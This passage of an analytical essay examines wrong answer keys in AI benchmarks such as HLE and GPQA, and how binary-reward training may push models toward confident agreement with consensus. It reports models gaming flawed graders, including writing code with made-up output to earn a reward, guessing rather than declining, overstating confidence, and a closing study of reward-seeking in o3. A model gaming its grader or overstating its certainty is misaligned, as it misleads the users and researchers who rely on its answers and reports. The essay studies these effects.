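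HLE's difficulty filter would produce this pattern. An easy question could get into HLE only if its key was wrong, and it becomes easy again once someone corrects the key. The dichlorobutane question would be one example. The revision process also favoured easier questions, because any that the experts could not work out went into the uncertain set.

A less favourable explanation is that the new keys moved towards the answers models tend to give. The model that proposed corrections received earlier models' responses along with the original key. Other models chose between proposed corrections and audited the results. Zhai and colleagues treat the models' output as supporting evidence and leave the decision to human experts, most of whom have master's degrees or doctorates. But an expert given a very hard question and a model's fluent solution may accept the solution without deriving the answer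 independently. The scores can't show how often this happened. Finding out would require specialists who hadn't seen any model's response to work through a sample of the revised items.

One published revision shows how the process can go wrong. The question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that the main model accepts or rejects. It asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both parts. HLE's original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips process the two steps slightly differently, so the numbers don't match exactly. The revised key is exactly 1, which follows from the algorithm's formula.

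Both answers are defensible, one for the mathematics and the other for real hardware. The item is ambiguous, and adding "assuming exact arithmetic" would fix it, but the team classed it as having a wrong answer. The original key may even be the kind of hands-on knowledge that HLE was meant to include. Another revision is more straightforward. A patient had a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and HLE's key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The new key is the midbrain, where that nerve has its nucleus.

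The team also has a commercial interest, since Alibaba develops the Qwen models and every developer benefits from higher scores. There is no sign that it favoured its own model. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, about the average, and did not overtake any other model. The table lists the same original scores for it as for Claude Opus 4.5 on both sets of items, which looks like a copying error. The gains quoted in the paper's text also differ from the table by up to about one point.

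### How much of HLE is contested

In biology and medicine, the audits mostly found keys that were plainly wrong. Among the items that Zhai and colleagues revised in these fields, 97.2 per cent of the answer faults were incorrect answers rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted ones. This figure alone is of little use for judging contested questions, because a reviewer can't correct a key when the evidence doesn't settle the answer, and such an item belongs in the uncertain set.

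Of the biology and medicine items that did not pass the first stage, reviewers judged 58.6 per cent of the keys valid and 38.2 per cent invalid, leaving about 3 per cent uncertain. If these fields failed the first stage as often as HLE as a whole, about 28 per cent of all biology and medicine items would have invalid keys. This estimate is very close to FutureHouse's figure, but both audits relied partly on AI models and could share some errors.

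FutureHouse was less sure about the remaining items, putting about 20 per cent of its questions in the "nuanced" group, which probably contains ambiguous items as well as contested ones. I estimate that between 3 and 20 per cent of questions in these fields are contested, and that the share is probably nearer the bottom of that range because unclear wording is so common.

In physics, engineering and the humanities, by contrast, reviewers judged fewer than 30 per cent of the keys valid among items that failed the first stage, and marked roughly two-thirds to three-quarters uncertain. For engineering and the humanities, this is mainly because the second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and the team put items from other fields in the uncertain set.

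Physics was within the team's scope, so its uncertain items need another explanation. Alibaba's reviewers probably lacked the time or the specialists to settle many of them. Scientific controversy is an unlikely explanation, because Yeadon and colleagues settled on a key for 79 of the 90 physics questions in their main study, and the 11 they dropped had faults in their wording or assumptions. The released data list a reason for each uncertain item, and one of the reasons used is "unresolved expert disagreement", so somebody could count the questions that may be contested.

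None of these audits would easily find a key that follows a mistaken consensus. FutureHouse compared answers with the published literature, which usually reflects the same consensus. HLE's difficulty filter had already removed many questions on which models gave the same answer as the question writer. HLE is therefore useful for studying wrong keys but poorly suited to finding errors that a whole field shares.

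### HLE-Rolling

HLE's organisers now maintain HLE-Rolling, a second version that they update as people report problems. The Center for AI Safety released the latest version on 17 September 2026, after a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. Phan and colleagues intend researchers to switch to HLE-Rolling when models reach the highest score that faulty answer keys allow on the original benchmark.

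Models have not yet reached the limit that unsound questions place on HLE scores. The highest score on the organisers' leaderboard for the original HLE is 54.8 per cent. If between 15.4 and 26 per cent of the questions are unsound, and a model matches the answer key on 15 per cent of those, a perfect model would score between 78 and 87 per cent. On the same assumptions, the leading model answers between 62 and 69 per cent of the sound questions correctly.

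The September version also replaces some easy questions with harder ones from a set that the organisers had kept private. Corrected keys tend to raise scores and harder questions tend to lower them, so a change in a model's score between versions does not show how many errors the organisers fixed. A question that every model fails is also more likely to have a wrong key than an easy one, because most models match the easy question's key, which is some evidence that the key is right. Unless specialists solved the new questions in full before the organisers added them, the replacements may have brought back some of the errors removed during the year.

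## Why training against a key may reward confident agreement

A wrong key in HLE or GPQA lowers a model's score by a fraction of a percentage point. When developers reward a model for matching similar keys, the keys also shape its later answers. Contested questions are the main worry, because the key gives the answer most specialists expect even though the evidence leaves room for another. The argument has four premises:

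1. The reward depends only on whether the response matches the key.
2. On contested questions, the key is usually the majority or textbook answer.
3. A binary reward gives nothing for hedging or for reasoned dissent.
4. What a model learns on these questions carries over to others.

If all four are true, training teaches a model to state the expected answer confidently, even when the evidence for it is thin.

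### HLE's grading prompt

The grading prompt that Phan and colleagues wrote for HLE clearly illustrates the first premise, although HLE is a test and its items should stay out of training. The prompt forbids the grader to solve the problem or argue for another answer, describes the key as "precise and unambiguous", and requires a "no" if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity. If a response contains no exact final answer, the grader records "None", which matches no key.

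When training rewards only a final answer that matches the key, a response that says the evidence is inconclusive fails, and so does one that makes a good case for a rival answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that rewarding only the final answer is a choice. If the aim were valid reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps would count as a false positive. By the same logic, a well-argued answer that contradicts the key would sometimes count as a false negative.

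A grader model might occasionally go against its instructions and accept a correct answer that contradicts a wrong key. Developers can also add other rewards, such as one for using the right format. Neither changes the basic design, in which an answer counts as correct only if it matches the key.

### How the expected answer becomes the key

HLE's organisers tried to keep contested questions out by prohibiting subjective questions and asking for answers that experts accept. In fields like psychology and philosophy, reviewers usually checked whether the author's rationale cited a book, a paper or a standard theory. These rules keep out eccentric keys, but they also favour well-known answers when a contested question is accepted. Reviewers could mark a question "unsure" if the answer did not convince them, and a minority view is more likely to get that mark.

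HLE still fits the second premise poorly, because its difficulty filter removed many questions on which models gave the expected answer. Collections of textbook questions fit it much better. The expected answer is whatever the key-writer's sources contain, which can lag behind what most experts now think. A question copied from a 1985 chapter on ulcers, for example, would reward "excess acid" long after specialists had changed their minds.

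### Why the best policy is to always give one answer

Suppose that on a certain type of question the evidence favours A over B by 60 to 40, but 80 per cent of key-writers would choose A. The training set has many such questions, and nothing in the wording reveals which answer the writer chose. If a model answers A with probability p and B the rest of the time, its average reward is

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

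Answering A 60 per cent of the time, to match the evidence, earns 0.56 on average. Answering A 80 per cent of the time, to match the key-writers, earns 0.68. Always answering A earns 0.80, the maximum. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a decision model, makes the general point that "such a reward trains the answer, not the probability".

The individual training steps lead to the same result. Four questions push the model towards A for every one that pushes it towards B. Under GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, the pushes in each direction are equally strong on average, so the model does not settle at answering A 80 per cent of the time.

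The formula does not include the 60 per cent support in the evidence. If the evidence favoured B by 60 to 40 but 80 per cent of key-writers chose A, always answering A would still earn the most.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They multiply it by a strength, β, and subtract the result from the reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the known solution to this problem:

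best probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β).

With two answers and a starting model that is evenly split, the solution takes only a few lines. Training maximises

0.2 + 0.6p − β[p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))].

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6 = β ln(p/(1 − p)), so the odds on A are exp(0.6/β). When β is 0.1, the odds are e⁶, or about 403 to 1, which gives A a probability of 99.75 per cent. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof for any number of answers.

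| Starting probability of A | Penalty strength β | Best probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 99.75% |
| 80% | 0.1 | 99.94% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 97.8% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 80% |
| 50% | 0.43 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% |

At a strength of 0.1, even a model that starts out giving B 99 per cent of the time should end up mostly giving A. A strength of 1.5 brings the model to 60 per cent, but only by coincidence, and it would severely limit the rest of the training. On a question whose key is certainly correct, a model that starts out evenly split would reach only 66 per cent.

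"Unsettled" does worse than B. Suppose the starting model answers "unsettled" half the time, and A and B a quarter of the time each. With a strength of 0.1, the best policy answers "unsettled" about once in 1,500 responses.

The penalty therefore limits the concentration on one answer but does not remove its cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces that concentration to the goal of maximising average reward. Dymetman notes that some developers leave the penalty out. The best policy is then to answer A every time.

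In practice, training stops before it reaches the optimum. Groups of answers that all receive the same reward also have no effect, and if a model answers A 90 per cent of the time, about 43 per cent of its groups of eight will be unanimous. Training therefore has the most influence on questions where the model still varies its answer, and on a contested question that variation may be the only sign of doubt.

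### What a binary reward does to hedging

The third premise needs a qualification, because a response that ends "A, though the evidence is thin" still matches a key of A. HLE asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score, so a model can explain its doubts, state 60 per cent confidence and still get the full mark. It loses the mark only if it refuses to choose or chooses a different answer.

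In theory, binary rewards could leave a model's caveats intact. Dymetman shows that as the penalty weakens, the ideal result approaches what he calls the filtered model, which produces only the starting model's rewarded responses, in their original proportions. If a third of those responses carried a caveat, a third of the filtered model's responses would too.

Dymetman argues that actual models usually can't represent the filtered model exactly, and that weakening the penalty then concentrates them on a few rewarded responses, which may or may not include those with caveats. A model may also be more likely to decline to answer when it responds cautiously. Suppose a model's assertive responses always end in A, while its careful ones end in A 60 per cent of the time and in "unsettled" otherwise. On a question with key A, assertive responses receive an average reward of 1 and careful ones 0.6.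 Training will favour the assertive style even though the grader never penalised a caveat.

Declining to answer is a simpler case. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that under binary grading, guessing is always a better strategy than declining, because any answer with some chance of matching the key earns more on average than no answer. Most tests use binary grading. Of ten influential evaluations that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025, only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

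### Rewarding calibration

An obvious response is to reward models for stating the right confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. Their reward is

match − (confidence − match)²,

where "match" is 1 if the answer agrees with the key and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model scores best on average by reporting the probability it actually holds.

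Damani and colleagues prove that, under this reward, the best confidence to state for any given answer is the chance that it will match the key. They also prove that if the model states its confidence this way, the best answer to give is the one most likely to match.

Not every proper scoring rule has the second property. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of matching the key would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so the model would earn more by giving the wrong answer.

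In the example above, A matches the key 80 per cent of the time. The average rewards are:

| Response and stated confidence | Binary reward | With the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| A, 100% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A, 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| A, 60% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B, 40% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| B, 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| No answer, 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A model maximises its expected reward by reporting 80 per cent, the chance that the key lists A, rather than 60 per cent, the support for A in the evidence. A model that reports 60 per cent gets the same expected reward as one that reports 100 per cent. Damani and colleagues' proof is correct, but it concerns the probability of matching the stored answer, which equals the probability of being right only if the stored answers are right.

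Adding the Brier term still helps, because a model that reports 80 per cent confidence is less misleading than one that reports 100. How much it helps depends on how much the key-writers disagree. If 98 of 100 examiners in 1980 would have keyed "excess acid" as the main cause of ulcers, the best-scoring report would have been 98 per cent. A well-informed dissenter who put 70 per cent on acid would have had an average Brier penalty of 0.098, five times the 0.0196 for reporting 98 per cent.

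The Brier term does not make declining worthwhile either. An answer with probability p of matching the key, stated with confidence p, scores p² on average, which is always more than zero. Changing this would require giving credit for "unsettled" as an answer.

### Random errors and shared misconceptions

A model can't learn to match errors it has no way of predicting. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a grading error random if, once we know whether the response is right, the error doesn't depend on the question or the response, and systematic if it does. The paper is about faulty graders, but the distinction also applies to faulty keys.

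A hypothetical training set has 1,000 questions that ask for the number of stereoisomers of a molecule. For 900 of them, the rule of thumb from the dichlorobutane example gives the right answer. The other 100 are exceptions, like 2,3-dichlorobutane. In one version of the set, 100 questions chosen at random have wrong keys. In a second version, the writers forgot the exceptions, so the wrong keys are on exactly the 100 questions where the rule fails.

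| Wrong keys | Matches for a model that counts correctly | Matches for a model that always uses the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 900 | 810 to 820 |
| The 100 exceptions | 900 | 1,000 |

Both versions of the key have an error rate of 10 per cent. If the errors are random, a model trained against the key still earns the most reward by getting the chemistry right, but if they are systematic, it earns more by following the rule of thumb.

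The surveys and theory of noisy rewards express this with a single factor. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a noisy grader by its false-positive and false-negative rates, and Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors multiply the learning signal by

1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

A grader that wrongly accepts 3 per cent of responses and wrongly rejects 10 per cent has a factor of 0.87 (1 − 0.03 − 0.10), so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. On the 100 exceptions, when a model chooses between the true count and the rule's count, the grader always rejects the true count and accepts the rule's count. Both error rates are then 100 per cent, so the factor is −1 and training moves the model away from the right answer.

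Egashira and colleagues trained two models to add and subtract decimals, using graders they had deliberately made unreliable. Random errors mostly just delayed learning. When the grader accepted near misses, nearly every response earned a reward by about step 50, and progress stalled. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", the models began to write code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The error rate at the start did not predict how badly training would go.

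Two other quantities were more informative: how much extra reward responses with the triggering feature earned, and how often the model produced that feature before training. A popular misconception can score highly on both, because it earns the reward wherever key-writers share it and the model has probably already encountered it often. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites the TruthfulQA benchmark as evidence that models reproduce familiar human misconceptions.

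However, a misconception earns a reward only on the questions it covers, unlike "python", which earned one on every question, so a complete collapse is unlikely. Gupta and Joshi class wrong reference answers based on a model's own mistakes as errors that gradually reduce accuracy. Training on misconceptions will probably produce a model that is usually right but reliably repeats the errors in its sources.

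Auditors have found some faults that are closer to random noise, namely MMLU's scrambled Virology keys and one-off mistakes by individual authors in HLE, and others that are closer to systematic errors, namely textbook errors and majority answers to contested questions. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes real annotation noise as often "systematic and ambiguous", and *Rate or Fate?* warns that labels written by AI models can add their own biases. If a developer has one model write all the keys, the same misconception may appear in hundreds of them.

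### Deferring to a consensus that is usually right

Agreeing with experts is often a good strategy, especially when they reached their view independently. Suppose 1,000 questions each have a consensus answer, and 950 of these answers are right. A model that always defers to the consensus gets 950 right. A second model disagrees with the consensus on 100 questions, correctly on 30 and wrongly on 70. It gets 950 + 30 − 70 = 910 right, so even a reward based on the truth would favour the first model.

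This is a good reply to anyone who treats agreeing with the key as a fault in itself. In the earlier example too, A is the right choice if one has to choose, and the only mistake is being confident in it.

The reply leaves out what the second model could have learned. If the keys follow the consensus, the model gets no reward for either its 30 correct dissents or its 70 mistakes. A reward based on the truth would reward the 30, and the model might learn what they had in common. For example, a consensus may depend on one large negative study, as the case against bacteria in ulcers largely did. With consensus keys, a model that gets better at spotting such cases only loses reward if it dissents on them.

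### If contested questions are rare

Contested questions may be too rare in training for this to matter much. DeepSeek used 22,000 science questions for reinforcement learning. About 66 of them would be contested at a rate of 0.3 per cent, the upper estimate for contested science in MMLU's detected faults, and 660 would be at 3 per cent, the low end of the estimate for HLE's biology and medicine questions. DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics questions probably include hardly any, and Gupta and Joshi found that most studies of noisy rewards also use mathematical tasks.

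Given these figures, a model is unlikely to learn much directly from contested keys. But if contested questions are rare, the model also gets almost no practice recognising them. It receives tens of thousands of rewards for committing to an answer and none for saying a question is open. This does no harm on settled questions, because the textbook answer is correct.

The argument can therefore hold even if few items are contested, but in a different form. A model could learn to commit to the textbook answer on settled questions, where that is right, and then do the same when someone asks it about an open one. This version depends less on the second premise and much more on the fourth.

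### Whether the habit spreads

Some evidence suggests that overconfidence spreads beyond the training questions. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary binary-reward training on one set of questions raised the average calibration error on six other sets from 0.40 to 0.46, although calibration was already poor before training. This result concerns confidence in general and does not show that models defer more to scientific consensus.

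A model might also learn to commit to one answer only on exam questions. Kalai and colleagues compare models with students, who guess more in exams than in everyday life. A model that learned this distinction could pick A in a multiple-choice test and still give a researcher a balanced account of the dispute. But people often ask chatbots short factual questions that look much like exam questions, so the two settings overlap.

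Other stages of training can evidently teach a model to decline to answer, despite the incentive to guess. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. The company's later GPT-5-mini declined far more often and made many fewer errors.

However, o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy alone. Kalai and colleagues argue that such scores matter because developers use them to choose data, architectures and algorithms. Benchmark keys can influence models in this way even if no one trains on them. A developer who compares two versions of a model on HLE and keeps the one with the higher score may keep the one that matched more unsound keys. This influence should be much weaker than a direct reward because the developer chooses among a limited number of versions.

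Training a model to say "I don't know" also may not teach it to recognise a contested question, because the two require different knowledge. A model that can't recall someone's birthday is missing a fact that others have. A model asked in 1980 what causes ulcers would have needed to say that the cause was uncertain, even if it knew the whole literature. Some later training may make matters worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases rewards on people's ratings of responses, rewards confidence whether or not the response is correct.

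### Believing the consensus or only reporting it

Two models could answer "excess acid" to the 1980 ulcer question for different reasons. The first believes it, in the limited sense that its predictions and plans all depend on the claim. The second gives the answer a grader is likely to reward, while its other predictions allow for an unknown cause. Both earn the same reward, so training against the key favours neither.

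A tester could ask each model to predict the result of a trial that gives antibiotics to ulcer patients. The first model should predict no benefit, while the second might give the antibiotics a reasonable chance of working. The tester could also tell the models that the marker prefers well-supported minority views, or that nobody will mark the answer. If a model's answer then changes, it was probably adapting to the marker. No single test would be conclusive, because the second model might treat the trial question as another exam and again give the expected answer.

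Dymetman reads the evidence on RLVR as suggesting that training mostly concentrates a model on solutions it could already produce. If so, the model may still be able to produce a minority view after training, and the second kind of model is the more likely result. This inference comes from studies of reasoning, not tests of scientific beliefs.

If researchers had asked in 1980 which treatments to test next, the first model would have proposed better ways to reduce acid, while the second might also have suggested antibiotics. But a doctor who asked only for the cause of ulcers would have received the same one-word answer from both models.

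## Experiments on training with wrong or uncertain keys

Since 2025, several teams have trained models on answer keys they knew to be wrong, to see how much harm the errors do. Most used mathematics, because researchers know the right answers and can corrupt any number of them. An early result suggested that wrong keys hardly matter, but later work traced much of that apparent robustness to one family of models and to faults in the data.

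### Large gains from worthless rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on DeepScaleR, a public collection of problems. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. To make wrong keys, they had the model answer each training question 64 times before GRPO training, took its most common answer, and kept only the questions where that answer was wrong. The keys in this run were therefore mistakes the model already tended to make.

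| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct key | 29.1 |
| Matching the untrained model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong key | 24.1 |
| A coin flip for each response | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI gained little from training with wrong keys or rewards assigned by coin flip, and some got worse. Even Qwen models gained less from such training on the 2025 edition of the AIME, a mathematics contest whose questions are newer than the models. Correct keys led to clearly higher scores there than the other rewards, which changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

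Shao and colleagues' first explanation was a habit they call code reasoning, in which the model writes its solution as a Python program without running it. The model was right in 60.9 per cent of responses with code and 28.0 per cent of those without. Training on worthless rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65 to about 90 per cent. This shift can explain only part of the gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, it would have raised the overall score by 8.2 points, from 49.4 to 57.6 per cent, which is about a third of the gain from training on wrong keys.

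In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO itself. The algorithm limits ("clips") how far one update can change a response's probability, and this limit can favour whatever the model already did often. Random rewards then strengthen existing behaviour without teaching the model anything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's responses are.

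A model's existing habits help only on tests that suit them. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), worthless rewards helped a Llama model on just two types of task, Operation and Counterfactual. The model almost never wrote code, so code reasoning can't explain the gains.

### Memorised tests and mislabelled errors

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 per cent of the problems and answered 53.6 per cent correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 per cent on a benchmark released after the model.

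The team then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen's performance on them. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's arithmetic.

Wu and colleagues also found that the official chat format lowers the untrained Qwen model's score, so much of the gain on MATH-500 only restored the performance it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related objection, that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model's score with a few worked examples in its prompt.

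A later study, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), looks inside the models for the memorised answers and links particular layers to the switch from reasoning to recall. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This is a loose test, since ordinary learning would produce the same change.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang re-examined the supposedly wrong keys that Shao and colleagues had used. In a first sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset stored only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different notation. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, a second model as judge, and manual checks to remove 16.4 per cent of the supposedly wrong keys, which left 12,769 problems.

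When they trained the same Qwen model on keys that really were all wrong, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct ones. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of 5.0 points on that benchmark. The gap was 10.0 points on problems from the AIME contest and 8.5 on problems from the AMC contest. The loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 at 100 per cent.

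The model trained on wrong keys still did about as well as one rewarded only for using the right answer format, and on a single attempt it beat the untrained model. With several attempts per problem, however, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points. At least in this experiment, some right answers became harder to recover, which counts against the hope that a model can still produce its other answers after training favours one of them.

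Judging from the training records, this is probably because the wrong keys came from a Qwen model's own errors, which made them easy for it to match. The model earned 149 per cent more reward on average than with correct keys, and its responses became shorter and less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". Of these experiments, this is the closest to training on a popular misconception, because the model already favours the wrong answer and the key confirms it.

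Zhu and Kang's other experiment used errors that people had made in BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn ordinary questions into database queries. They checked 600 of its examples by hand and corrected 372, or 62 per cent. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on each version. The models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test.

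This is better evidence about real keys than any of the experiments with artificial errors, because human mistakes tend to follow patterns. But an error rate of 62 per cent is far above any credible estimate for MMLU, GPQA or HLE. If a science training set had wrong keys at the rates found in those benchmarks, the mathematics results suggest that accuracy would fall by perhaps one to a few points. A loss that small would be easy to miss, and measuring it would not identify which questions the model now gets wrong.

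### Which wrong keys do the damage

Some of the disagreement arises because "random" errors can mean different things. According to Zhu and Kang, Lv and colleagues flipped up to 40 per cent of rewards at random and still saw large gains. Independent flips like these weaken the learning signal without reversing it, whereas a wrong key rejects the right answer every time.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared wrong keys that a model's answers can match with wrong keys they can't. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. In one set of runs, the wrong keys were strings the model was unlikely ever to write, and in the other they were wrong answers it had just produced. The table gives the average score on six mathematics tests and the score on GPQA Diamond, both in per cent.

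| Share of wrong keys | Mathematics: unmatchable keys | Mathematics: model's own errors | GPQA Diamond: unmatchable keys | GPQA Diamond: model's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 37.4 | 30.3 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 29.8 | 25.3 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 28.8 | 24.7 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 27.3 | 12.6 |

A wrong key that the model's answers never match mostly wastes the question. Wrong keys taken from the model's own errors did more harm, whatever the share of wrong keys. When 90 per cent of the keys were wrong in this way, the model ended up worse than before training, when it had scored 24.8 per cent in mathematics and 14.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond.

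Guessing among GPQA's four options should give 25 per cent, so the untrained model's score of 14.1 per cent suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Much of its later gain may come from learning to pick a letter. With 198 questions, each score also has a sampling error of about three points. The mathematics scores are more reliable, and a larger run with 4,000 problems and half the keys wrong gave the same order.

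A third kind of random key did the most harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced the keys with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, their model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than it had before training. A likely reason is that a response occasionally matched the key by chance. If only one response in a group of 16 earns the reward, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9, which strongly reinforces it. Yang and colleagues' strings did less harm because hardly any response could match them.

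Sound keys can also protect a model from wrong ones. In one run where half the keys were the model's own errors, its most common answer was soon right on over 60 per cent of the training problems, including those with wrong keys. It had learned methods from the sound problems and applied them to the others. Yang and colleagues derive a limit on how many wrong keys this can overcome:

tolerable share = γC ÷ (γC + W)

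C is the average strength of the push from a sound key, and W is the average strength of the push from a wrong one. The factor γ measures how much learning from a sound question helps on a question with a wrong key. If C and W are equal, the limit on the share of wrong keys is 50 per cent when γ is 1 and 20 per cent when γ is 0.25. If γ is zero, the limit is zero whatever the strengths of the pushes.

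Mathematics is a favourable case for training with wrong keys, because the same algebra works in thousands of problems. Scientific facts can be less connected. For example, knowing what snakeflies eat does not help a model work out what causes ulcers. The stereoisomer example from the previous section is worse still, because the rule of thumb gives the keyed answer whenever the key is right, so training on correctly keyed questions never corrects it. The derivation also assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong answer in the key, which is false when the wrong answer is a popular misconception.

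Changing the algorithm did not make up for wrong keys. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO with half the keys wrong, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys. One variant corrects for a known error rate, and they gave it the true rate. However, it assumes that every question is equally likely to have a wrong key, which was not true in this experiment.

### Confidence after binary-reward training

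The argument is about confident agreement, so confidence matters as well as accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs mixed with distractors. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The table compares the untrained model with one trained on a binary reward and one trained with the Brier term.

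| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The binary reward lowered calibration error on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose. The trained model's accuracy of 63 per cent and calibration error of 0.37 add up to 1, as expected if it states nearly 100 per cent confidence in every answer. The same sum puts the untrained model's average confidence at about 93 per cent. On the six other tests, accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence increased the calibration error. The trained model's confidence also did not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

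Training had not rewarded the model for sounding sure. The model gave only its reasoning and an answer during training, and the researchers first asked for its confidence when they tested it. Because of the missing paragraphs, the text provided for two-thirds of the training questions did not fully support any answer, yet every question had a key to match. This makes the result more relevant to contested questions than it looks. The comparison is imperfect, because the training questions do have known answers, and the model may have remembered some of them.

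*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) provides similar evidence. It reports that training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a binary reward raised its average confidence on AIME problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Confidence rose even on problems the model got wrong.

The Brier term helps, and most of the benefit comes from the reward itself. When Damani and colleagues only prompted the binary-reward model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on the other tests fell from 0.46 to 0.39, still far above the 0.21 of the model trained with the Brier term. Training on mathematics problems gave a similar pattern. But when even the Brier-trained model gave several incompatible answers to a question outside its training set, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100 per cent. This matters for disputed questions because the model could be fairly sure of two conflicting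 answers.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested a range of rewards, some favouring overconfidence and some underconfidence, and the models' confidence tended to shift in the direction the reward favoured.

### Guessing as the winning strategy

Kalai and colleagues' argument that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing also explains why developers might keep an overconfident model. If two models can correctly answer the same 70 of 100 four-option questions, one that guesses on the other 30 scores about 77 and one that declines to answer them scores 70, even though the first gives about 22 wrong answers.

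Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to an earlier stage, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. They show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of all the birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but tests that give no credit for declining discourage this.

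Kalai and colleagues offer a proof about incentives and a survey of benchmarks, but they trained no model to test the argument. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Their closest evidence to a before-and-after comparison is a chart from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which shows that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards. GPT-4's training relied heavily on human ratings, so the chart is weak evidence about answer keys.

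Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which later training also reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Experts reject those beliefs, so the people who wrote the training material could recognise them as false. Such training would not correct a misconception that the experts share.

### What a model believes the grader rewards

A model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and then supply it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in four snapshots from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

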